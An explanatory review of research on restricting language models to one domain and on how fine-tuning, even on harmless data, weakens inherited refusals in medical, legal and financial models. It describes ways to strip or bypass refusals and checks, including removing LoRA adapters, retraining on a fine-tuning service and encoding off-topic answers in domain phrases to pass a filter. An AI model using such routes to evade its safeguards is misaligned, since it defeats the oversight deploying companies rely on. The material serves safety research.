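Suppose *L* gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of 0.1. *G* gives each token 0.05 if the reply is about dentistry and 0.01 if it is about chemistry. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 1 per token for the dental reply and about 3.3 for the chemistry reply, so with *k* = 2, VALID releases the dental reply and blocks the chemistry reply. With one attempt, the limit for the chemistry reply is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about one in a hundred trillion.

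If an attacker writes a more persuasive prompt, the chemistry reply fails the check by a wider margin. Raising *L*'s probability for each chemistry token from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, increases the ratio. The reply can pass only under a prompt that makes *L* unlikely to write it.

### What the guarantee costs and leaves out

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, *L* was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and *G* had 184 million weights. The off-topic replies came from a general question-answering dataset with the medical categories removed.

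A 10⁻⁵ certificate limits the chance of each off-topic reply in the test set to one in 100,000. To meet it, VALID had to reject 15% of valid medical answers. On a medical benchmark, a question counted as correct only if *L* chose the right option and VALID accepted the full reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% with no certificate to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing more attempts recovers some valid answers but raises the limit in proportion.

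A busy service may need one of the stricter levels. Emde and colleagues give the example of a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. That is one in about 315 million requests, so they suggest a level of about 10⁻⁹.

Even this example somewhat overstates the protection, because the certificate limits the probability of each forbidden reply separately, not the probability of giving any forbidden reply. Instructions for making a toxic gas can be worded in so many ways that a tiny limit on each wording does not add up to a small limit on all of them. Emde and colleagues give the formula for the total but note that nobody can compute it in practice. It is also impossible to list every forbidden reply, so the certificates in their experiments cover a finite collection of off-topic texts.

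The guide model also evaluates a reply without its question. In another of their examples, a tax assistant could sensibly answer "once a year" when asked how often a report is due, but it might give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. *G* also represents meaning too poorly to distinguish a correct answer from a similarly worded wrong one. The insurer could use VALID to keep its product on dental claims, but not to ensure that the billing codes are correct.

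*G* is the only part of the system that lacks the general model's other knowledge, which it never learned. *L* still has all of that knowledge and writes the chemistry answer before VALID discards it.

### Detecting off-topic requests from internal features

Screening requests before the model answers avoids this wasted work. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, screen requests by tracking how a model processes them from layer to layer. They use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that represent a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as company acquisitions or software updates.

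For each request, the detector takes the ten strongest features in every layer, after leaving out those that are active in almost any text. From valid requests alone, it estimates how often each feature in one layer accompanies each feature in the next:

*p*(*j* | *i*) = (times *i* and *j* occur together + α) / (total pairs that include *i* + α*D*)

Here *D* is the number of features in a layer, about 16,000, and α is a small constant that keeps the probability of an unseen pair above zero. A new request scores as off-topic if its pairs of features are improbable on average. The company doesn't need examples of off-topic requests or have to change the model.

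Shaheen and Mendelson tested the detector on two Gemma-2 models, with two and nine billion weights, and compared it with an older method that uses the ratio between the probabilities a model gives a text before and after fine-tuning on valid examples. For a company, the fairest way to compare detectors is to set each one to catch 95% of off-topic requests and count how many valid requests it wrongly flags.

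When the valid texts were newsgroup posts and the off-topic texts were film reviews, the new detector wrongly flagged 62% of valid texts with the smaller model and 34% with the larger. The older method wrongly flagged under 2% with either. The new detector did better than the older method on finer distinctions, such as separating one category of news story from three others. With the smaller model, it wrongly flagged 3% to 51% of valid stories, depending on the category, compared with 67% to 80% for the older method.

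Some of the remaining errors come from the categories themselves. A detector trained on business news accepted a technology story about Intel's profits, which a human editor could reasonably have filed under business. The detector did worse on a dataset of requests with 150 narrow purposes, where it wrongly flagged 83% of valid requests with the smaller model and 48% with the larger. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features that are too coarse to separate so many similar purposes. An insurer whose product should handle dental claims but not medical ones might have the same problem.

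### If somebody else fine-tunes the model

Yunis and colleagues assumed an attacker who could edit only the text of a request, not the system prompt. Emde and colleagues' proof covers every possible prompt, but their experiments did not include an attacker who retrains the general model. Shaheen and Mendelson tested unmodified models on ordinary datasets. We can therefore only infer what fine-tuning would do to each kind of scoping, and the answer depends on whether the company still runs the model.

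A person who downloads the weights can leave out the system prompt, the probe, the feature detector or VALID, since none of them is part of the weights. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and circuit breakers change the weights themselves, so the refusals they train stay with the downloaded model. But Yunis and colleagues applied all three with LoRA, so anyone who has the added matrices separately can leave them out. Anyone can also download the starting models for free and use those instead.

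A customer of an online fine-tuning service can do neither, but can train the model on off-topic requests paired with proper answers. Yunis and colleagues taught the refusals in only 256 steps of supervised fine-tuning. Undoing the refusals may take no more steps than that, because other suppressed behaviour has returned quickly under retraining.

VALID is the most promising method here because its limit contains *k*, *T* and *G* but not *L*, so it also holds for a general model that a customer has fine-tuned to answer chemistry questions. This requires the company to check every reply and take *L*(*y* | *x*) from the fine-tuned model that wrote it. If the company kept using the old model's probabilities, a reply could pass because the old model assigned it a low probability, even if the fine-tuned model wrote it every time. The limit also applies only to particular texts, not to the information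 in them. A customer could in principle train the model to spell out chemistry answers in a code made of dental phrases, to which *G* might assign fairly high probabilities.

A probe or feature detector could also stay in place, but fine-tuning shifts the activations it depends on. The company could avoid this by running the detector on an untouched copy of the original model, but it would then have to run two models. Gemini's filter for known texts still partly worked after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model, which is the closest thing to a real test of an outside check.

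Circuit breakers are the hardest case to judge. They disrupt the model's internal processing of a rejected task as well as its final words, which could make the task harder to recover than it would be after an ordinary refusal. However, turning activations at right angles to their old direction doesn't necessarily destroy the information in them, and Yunis and colleagues measured only how far the activations had moved. Training a new probe could show whether the information is still there, and a recovery test could show how quickly the task comes back. Yunis and colleagues' scoping runs took at most 512 steps in the default set-up, so a recovery test of similar length would need little compute.

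## Medical, legal and financial models compared with the general models they came from

Scoping teaches a specialised model new refusals, and the model also inherits refusals from the safety training of its starting model. The inherited refusals may not survive fine-tuning, though a company that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes or contracts usually expects them to. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on two collections of everyday instructions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful replies, on average. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews this experiment and several later ones that agree with it.

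Medical, legal and financial models show less consistent changes from the general models they came from. Some refuse fewer harmful requests and others refuse more. The size of the change, and sometimes its direction, also depends on how researchers score the replies. Few of these comparisons also test general skills, so the evidence about refusals is much better than the evidence about knowledge.

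An early comparison, Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*, found that three versions of Llama-2-7B, adapted to biomedicine, finance and law, gave harmful replies to between 26.4% and 27.6% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original. Because the three rates are so close, the field probably mattered less than the training method. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Cisco has an interest in the result because it sells security products for AI.

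### Medical models in a simulated hospital

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from. Each model controlled a robot in a simulated hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The system prompt described the room and listed 11 skills, such as picking up an object or switching a machine on or off. The model could refuse each instruction or choose a skill and return it in a fixed format that software can read. No physical robot carried out the actions, and a program simply acknowledged each one.

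The test set contained 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, including theft of supplies, breaches of privacy, physical abuse and delays in an emergency. One instruction was for the robot to ignore a sounding alarm, and another was for it to give one patient medicine labelled for someone else. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions for six categories but refused to write them for the other three, so the researchers used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for those.

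A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, judged each reply against the nine ethical principles of the American Medical Association. The main score was

violation rate = replies that break at least one principle / all replies

Across all 72 models in the study, general and medical, the average was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

The medical models' violation rates were on average 3.4 percentage points lower than those of their starting models, but only seven of the 14 improved. A difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.451). The results differed fairly consistently between developers. The UltraMedical models, made from Llama 3 and 3.1, had lower violation rates than their starting models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher ones. Google's MedGemma did worse than its starting model at 4 billion weights but better at 27 billion.

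Many of the starting models already refused rarely, so the comparison can easily miss a loss of safety. Four of the six medical families came entirely from Llama models, and the 17 Llama-family models in the study averaged 80.7%, with none below 60%. The 14 pairs also come from only six projects, so they are weaker evidence than 14 independent trials.

Nakao and Takemoto then retested the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, using prompts that included a reminder to behave responsibly. At least four of these models were medical: two versions of Med42, one of Aloe and the smaller MedGemma. The reminder lowered the average rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

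The smaller MedGemma refused 7.0% of a matching set of 270 harmless instructions without the reminder and 96.3% with it. Yet its violation rate on the harmful instructions was still at least 71.9%, the lowest rate for any of the 17 models. A model that refuses nearly all harmless instructions would be expected to refuse most harmful ones too. One of the 11 skills was to take no action, which may partly explain the discrepancy. Doing nothing could count as refusing to help a patient, but also as obeying an instruction to ignore an alarm.

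The harmless instructions helped check whether models achieved low violation rates by refusing everything. Few did, and the average refusal rate on these instructions was 11.9%. But the five-point scale for these replies runs from full compliance to outright refusal, with no score for a model that tries to help and fails. The test therefore would not clearly show whether medical training had damaged a model's ability to plan a sequence of actions.

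The fixed output format also limits how far the results apply to ordinary chat. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier evidence that models refuse less reliably when they must produce structured output. Because OpenAI models wrote, checked and judged the instructions, any bias they share could affect the whole study.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, found that in both pairs it compared, the medical model gave less safe replies than the general model it was made from. It scored replies from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest) in conversations designed to lead a model gradually towards an unethical answer. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights scored 5.60, and II-Medical, the medical model made from it, scored 4.50. For the versions with 32 billion weights, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. Both pairs come from the same medical project, so the drop may reflect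 that project's training data more than medical training in general.

### Small models before and after training

Each developer of a medical model chooses its own data and method, so the finished model can differ from its starting model in many ways at once. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) kept the method constant and varied the model and the field. The three models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), Google's Gemma-2 (2.6 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion).

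The healthcare data consisted of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and yes/no/maybe questions about research papers. The legal data covered court decisions and contract clauses, and the financial data combined general questions with sentences to classify by sentiment. Paramkusham trained each model with LoRA, using *r* = 16 and three passes through the data in batches of 32. For the 9,502 healthcare examples, that is about 890 steps, close to the 940 estimated earlier for the insurer's dental claims.

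TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that language models often answer fluently but falsely, was the closest thing to a test of general skill. The score is the share of probability a model gives to the true answers among those offered. To test safety, Paramkusham gave each model 200 undisguised harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. A program counted a reply as a refusal if its first 600 characters contained one of 24 phrases, such as "I cannot". The table gives averages over three training runs.

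| Model | Field | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | Harmful requests not refused, before | Harmful requests not refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Healthcare | 0.374 | 0.367 | 100% | 97.0% |
| TinyLlama | Legal | 0.374 | 0.370 | 100% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama | Finance | 0.374 | 0.355 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-2 | Healthcare | 0.531 | 0.462 | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 | Legal | 0.531 | 0.523 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
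| Gemma-2 | Finance | 0.531 | 0.475 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | Healthcare | 0.434 | 0.408 | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | Legal | 0.434 | 0.456 | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | Finance | 0.434 | 0.456 | 8.5% | 11.2% |

TinyLlama refused no requests before training, so its refusal rate could not fall. The other two models refused less after every kind of training in the table, but the average change was only 3.8 percentage points. The largest change was in Gemma-2, which failed to refuse three of 200 requests before healthcare training and about 24 afterward. When Paramkusham repeated the training on data with misleading statements mixed in, the changes were similar, with one small improvement.

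Skill and refusal did not always change in the same direction. Gemma-2 got worse at both after healthcare and finance training, but Llama 3.2 scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA and refused slightly less after legal and finance training. A buyer who saw only the TruthfulQA score might assume that the model had also become safer.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true statements to common errors, which is only a small part of general ability. A model could forget how to balance a chemical equation and still keep its TruthfulQA score, so these results add little to what studies of forgetting have found about lost knowledge.

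### Refusals that the scorer missed

After legal training, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.2 did not refuse rose from 8.5% to 10.2%, but the first version of Paramkusham's study reported a rise from 13.0% to 70.2%. The program that counted refusals looked for phrases such as "I can't" with straight apostrophes, and the fine-tuned model often wrote them with curly ones. Paramkusham got the lower figures by correcting the program and scoring the same replies again.

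Fine-tuning changed the wording of the model's refusals far more than how often it refused. Phrase lists have a general weakness in detecting refusals after fine-tuning, which is meant to change a model's style. A list may cover the starting model's wording but miss refusals that the specialised model writes in the vocabulary of its new field.

Detecting refusals with a list of phrases can also make a model look safer than it is. *TRIDENT* (2025), a test of safety in finance, medicine and law, describes models that declined to give unethical legal advice and then listed tactics that could still help someone misuse the law. A program that checks only for phrases such as "I cannot" would count such a reply as a refusal.

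In the corrected scores, any reply without a refusal phrase still counts as unsafe, even if it has nothing to do with the request. Gemma-2's healthcare training consisted of questions with very short answers, so the model may have answered some of the 24 requests it did not refuse with a useless "B" or "yes". Paramkusham acknowledges that the method can count off-topic replies as harmful and recommends checking the replies with a trained classifier.

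### The same training with different scores

Fraser and colleagues tested how much safety scores vary when nothing important about the training changes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the two kinds of general instruction data that Qi and colleagues had used, with 14,624 examples in each set. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which determine chance details such as the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They also did a further set of runs on answers that a model had written itself, which brought the total to 150 versions.

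Each version then received 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The benchmark's own evaluator, a Mistral model trained for the task, classified whether each reply fulfilled the request.

After fine-tuning on the ordinary instruction data, both models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than before with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through one dataset, Llama fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A researcher who used only one seed could report either figure, and could mistake the difference for the effect of a new safety method.

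Test results can vary with temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. When Fraser and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, the fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average, but the Mistral models showed no clear change. Results also differed when the researchers repeated the whole test on the same model at 0.7. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user in one run and produced a racist answer in another.

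Paramkusham's results varied widely between seeds. In one attempt to preserve Gemma-2's refusals during finance training, three models that differed only in their training seed failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of harmful requests. The average, about 29%, is not close to any of the three results.

Fraser and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online fine-tuning service. After training on the same data, it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests, whereas the two open models fulfilled more. They suspect OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning, and outside researchers cannot separate the effect of those measures from the effect of the data. A company that uses such a service may therefore get a safer model than one that trains a downloaded model on the same examples.

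Their judge's verdicts also did not separate a model's willingness to comply from its ability to do so. Asked for insults to use against a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, a fine-tuned Llama model replied with a rambling remark about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled. The fine-tuned Mistral model replied with a list of insults. A separate tool that estimates how offensive readers would find a text scored the Llama reply 0.04 out of 1 and the Mistral reply 0.90, yet both added equally to the measured harmfulness.

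### When a one-letter answer counts as unsafe

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, examined this confusion more closely. The study comes from the same Canadian group as Fraser and colleagues' and covers four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with one to eight billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned each on five datasets, none of them medical, legal or financial. One contained general instructions, and the others had answers that a program could check:

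- school mathematics problems with written solutions
- science questions with written reasoning
- school science questions answered with a single letter
- reading questions answered "true" or "false"

The models were trained with LoRA under four settings and saved after each of five passes through the training data. The safety test used 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

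Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and fell later. By the end, the two models with eight billion weights were about as safe as before fine-tuning. The Qwen model with four billion weights had become safer, though it had started with a high rate of harmful replies. Only the smallest Llama model was worse on average. Accuracy on the new task was generally highest after the last pass, so a company that picks its most accurate version would often avoid the most harmful ones.

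This differs from Fraser and colleagues' results, where further passes either raised harmfulness or left it at its new, higher level. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Fraser and colleagues used a rate ten times lower and larger batches, so all five of their passes may have changed the weights less than a single pass in the later study. The results also depend on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also ran the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures compliance, on their versions trained on general instructions. For the smallest Llama model, the two judges' results often moved in opposite directions, with harmful replies becoming less common between the first and last passes while compliance rose overall. A model can comply with a request without saying anything that Llama Guard classifies as harmful.

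The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful. The figure for each dataset comes from the version of the model that was most accurate on the new task.

| Training data | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | Qwen, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| Mathematics with solutions | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
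| Science with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Science, one-letter answers | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| True or false | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The two sets of science questions had very different effects on the Qwen models. The larger model gave harmful replies to 5.7% of the unsafe prompts after training on written reasoning, and to 35.8% after training on single-letter answers. Taken at face value, the second result would mean that school science questions had destroyed much of the model's safety training.

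The researchers read the replies and found that models trained on one-letter or one-word answers often responded to unsafe requests in the same format. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe. In one example, a user who claimed to have killed a friend asked for a guide to destroying the evidence. A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard classified the reply as unsafe, even though it doesn't help the user destroy evidence. Llama Guard was probably unreliable on these replies because its training data contained few such exchanges.

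Some reports of lost safety may therefore reflect a change in answer format. A model that answers every question with a letter no longer gives useful answers in prose, at least by default. A harmfulness score records this as a loss of refusals, even though a single letter doesn't help a criminal. The score also doesn't show whether the model could still explain how to destroy evidence if a user got it to write full sentences again.

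Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence beside every safety score. They used perplexity, which they calculated with GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the reply and *p*ᵢ is the probability GPT-2 assigns to token *i*. Less predictable text has higher perplexity. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.1, perplexity is 10. Among the versions of the smaller Qwen model, the harmfulness rate tended to rise with perplexity.

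High perplexity is a crude sign that a judge's verdict may be unreliable. The billing code for a porcelain crown would probably have high perplexity even as a correct reply to a dental claim, and a fluent reply about the wrong subject could have low perplexity.

The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on mathematics, the larger Llama model gave far fewer harmful replies than its starting model to the SORRY-Bench prompts, but more to another set that the researchers had selected for clearly harmful intent. The same judge scored the replies to both sets. Depending on which prompts it used, a vendor could truthfully report that fine-tuning had made the model safer or less safe.

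### What the comparisons agree on

None of the before-and-after comparisons found that specialist training reliably strengthens a model's refusals. UltraMedical shows that a medical model can refuse more than its starting model, but most of the other medical families in the hospital test had at least one version that refused less. Small drops in refusals are common in models that companies download and train themselves. Cisco's figures suggest that large drops are possible, but a faulty scorer can produce collapses like those reported for Llama 3.2 and the Qwen models.

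The starting model often matters more than the specialisation. In Nakao and Takemoto's analysis of 45 downloadable models, an increase of one standard deviation in size was associated with a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower, and a release date one standard deviation later with a rate 13 points lower. The average difference between medical models and their starting models was 3.4 points. These are correlations, but they suggest that an insurer who builds on an old, small model may get weak refusals however carefully it chooses its dental data. Weak starting models could also partly explain why several legal and financial models had the lowest safety scores in *TRIDENT*.

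The form of the answers in the training data seems to matter at least as much as the subject. Training the same Qwen models on written reasoning had very different effects from training them on single-letter answers, although both datasets taught science. In Paramkusham's experiment the field did appear to matter, since Gemma-2 lost almost none of its refusals after legal training and more after healthcare training. But those datasets also differed in length and format, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the field from the effect of these differences. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals for several other reasons, which researchers have studied mainly with general instruction data.

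A specialised model can keep some aspects of safety and lose others. *FinTrust* (2025) tested 11 models on financial tasks and found that models built for finance did well in certain respects, such as fairness towards individuals. A good fairness score is not evidence that the same model would refuse to help with fraud.

These studies rarely measure refusal and relevant knowledge in the same model, which is their most serious gap on hazardous capabilities. Ignoring an alarm takes no medical expertise, so the hospital test cannot show whether a medical model has kept the expertise needed for more sophisticated harm.

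## Why harmless training data weakens refusals

Benign fine-tuning uses data that contains nothing harmful and isn't meant to weaken refusals. Examples include the dental claims and the general instructions that made Fraser and colleagues' two open models fulfil more unsafe requests. Researchers have several explanations for why such data weakens refusals. Safety training may change little beyond the opening words of a reply. Later training may pull a model back towards a more permissive state. Or the data may include answers to requests that the model would have declined, which teaches it to decline less.

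The explanations partly overlap, and each has some experimental support, but none reliably predicts which models will lose their refusals. Lost refusals usually return quickly when someone tries to restore them, which suggests that fine-tuning suppresses them more than it erases them. However, the best-known recovery experiment lacked a control.

### The opening words of a refusal

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two of these models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model of similar size began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

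These openings have a large effect even on a model without safety training. The pretrained version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned from pretraining that, in ordinary text, a sentence that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply with the request.

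Safety training can therefore succeed by changing very little. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest | request, first token)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the model almost never gives the answer, even if the second factor stays close to one. Qi and colleagues compared the pretrained and safety-trained versions of both models along the text of harmful answers and found that the KL divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. They attribute this to the training examples. People don't normally write a reply that starts to explain a burglary and then refuses, and a model that always refuses at once never produces a half-finished harmful answer for training to penalise.

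Fine-tuning can easily disturb a safeguard concentrated in a few tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples designed to weaken its refusals, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Its token probabilities changed most at the start of the reply.

They also fine-tuned both models on three harmless tasks. In one version, a penalty kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to those of the original model and constrained later tokens only weakly. The table shows the share of harmful instructions that each model answered harmfully after training.

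| Training data | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, opening protected | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.5% | n/a | 1.8% | n/a |
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Protecting the opening preserved most of Llama's refusals, which is good evidence that the opening matters. With this protection, Llama scored slightly lower on the summaries (50.1 instead of 51.7), and its accuracy on mathematics fell further (37.4% instead of 41.7%).

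This explanation doesn't fully account for the results in the Gemma columns. Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in the first few tokens, yet the harmless data barely affected its refusals. Concentration may make a model vulnerable, but something else must determine whether a given dataset weakens its refusals.

Safety training also leaves traces beyond the opening words of a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and examined the activations at that point. The paper reports that these activations separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly the further the answer had run. Information that a text is harmful is therefore available deep into a reply, even where it has little effect on the next word.

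Dental training changes the opening of every reply. If a billing code displaces "I cannot", the product's safety depends on what it writes next.

### A pull towards earlier behaviour

Another explanation starts from the fact that pretraining uses far more data than safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it briefly. They derive that when a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

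change in fit ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

If pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety training a billion, the model's fit to the safety data would worsen about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. They call this property elasticity.

The derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also leaves out the learning rate and the number of steps, both of which strongly affected forgetting in the experiments described earlier. Ji and colleagues assume a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they name as the theory's main limitation.

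In the main experiment, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies were safer at first, but their safety declined faster before levelling off, and they ended up less safe. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the proposed explanation that more safety training moves a model further from its stable pretrained state, so the force pulling it back is stronger.

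This experiment used unsafe replies rather than harmless data. Training on unsafe replies is enough to move a model away from safe behaviour, so the rapid decline could happen without any tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea with harmless data. They needed an estimate of what a safety-trained model would be like without its safety training. A pretrained model is a poor substitute because it doesn't yet work as an assistant, so they gave pretrained models a short course of ordinary helpful conversations. They then compared average activations on the same harmful prompts:

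*v* = μ(helpful-only model) − μ(safety-trained model)

The result, *v*, is a direction in activation space that points from the safety-trained model towards the permissive one. Nine helpful-only models, made from three collections of conversations, gave similar directions.

Next, they fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on general instructions, school mathematics or a structured data format. They measured how far its activations moved along *v* between saved checkpoints, as a share of the total distance the activations moved. In the five runs that followed a pilot, this share was 29.5%. In a comparison that kept the variation between prompts but removed the shared direction, 95% of values were below 6.8%. The drift along *v* is therefore real, but most of the movement was in other directions.

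To test whether the drift affects refusals, Poppi and Lukas penalized movement along *v* during training. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe replies to 2.8% of 500 harmful prompts. After 100 steps on general instructions, the rate was 24.6% with ordinary training and 5.7% with the penalty. Rewarding movement along *v* raised it to 48.8%. The rates fell in the same order in all six models they tested, which had 3 to 14 billion weights.

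However, when Poppi and Lukas penalised movement along five random directions instead of *v*, four of them also reduced unsafe replies. The average reduction across all five was 9.3 percentage points, against 9.0 for *v* in the same set of runs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from restricting the model's movement in general. The advantage of *v* is that the researchers could choose it before seeing the results, while they could identify the useful random directions only afterwards.

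These results make it unlikely that refusals depend on a separate part of the model that a developer could freeze while training the rest. Changes to the model's weights in many directions affect refusals, and the changes that teach a harmless task overlap with those that weaken refusals.

The drift also seems to be more towards a helpful assistant without safety training than towards the raw pretrained model. In a smaller Llama, the activations moved more in line with the helpful-only direction than with a direction pointing to the pretrained model. On each of 64 new harmful prompts, a small movement along *v* favoured openings that begin the task over openings that refuse. The drift in the activations and the loss of the opening words in the text may therefore be partly the same change.

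### Answering requests the model used to decline

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the change in behaviour the training data requires matters more than the data's content. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Training on proper answers to these requests teaches the model to answer where it would have refused, and it may then answer harmful requests too.

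To test this, Wang and colleagues altered harmless requests so that the model would tend to refuse them, and paired them with their original, harmless answers. They made four versions of one set of 100 examples. Before training, Llama 3.1 refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in these versions. After training on each version, its average harmfulness score on a separate set of harmful requests was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Training on the unaltered requests with the same answers left the score at 1.00. Wang and colleagues ran each training only once.

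Training on data that the model often refused at first did not always weaken its refusals. In another comparison, the model initially refused 94% of one training set and 91% of another, but it failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the first and 69% after training on the second. The first set, unlike the second, had a surface feature that the model could learn to ignore, so it could fit the data by making a narrow exception.

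A filter for harmful content would not catch this problem. Llama Guard, the classifier mentioned earlier, flagged none of the examples in Wang and colleagues' main altered dataset, but training on them clearly weakened refusals in all three models they tested. The training also did not make Llama generally less cautious or less coherent in any obvious way. It refused 3.5% of ordinary harmless instructions after training, compared with 3.0% before.

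Real data might meet the same conditions by accident. Doctors ask about lethal doses and addictive drugs, and a cautious general model may decline some of those questions until medical training teaches it to answer. This could be one reason Paramkusham's Gemma-2 lost more refusals after healthcare training than after legal training. If so, training on dental claims should weaken refusals very little, because the claims contain little that a model would refuse.

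This account doesn't explain all the losses from harmless data. Poppi and Lukas fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary instructions and saw unsafe replies rise to 24.6%. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, its harmfulness score stayed at 1.00. Both teams took their instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and answers. However, Poppi and Lukas used full fine-tuning while Wang and colleagues used LoRA, and the teams also used different test prompts and scoring. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

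### Which examples do the most damage

Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work by Luxi He and others, who picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in their effect on a model's activations or weights. Wang and colleagues tested 100 Alpaca examples selected this way. The model had refused only 2% of them before training, so there were few refusals to unlearn. Training on them still raised Llama 3.1's harmfulness score to between 1.59 and 2.24 on three sets of harmful requests. After training on ordinary Alpaca examples, the scores were between 1.13 and 1.69.

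Choosing the safest harmless examples reduces the loss of refusals but does not prevent it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) ranks harmless examples by how much the weight changes they would cause conflict with safety. In one setting, a model trained on 100 random examples complied with 83.0% of harmful requests, while one trained on the 100 least conflicting examples complied with 54.2%. The rate stayed above 52% in every setting.

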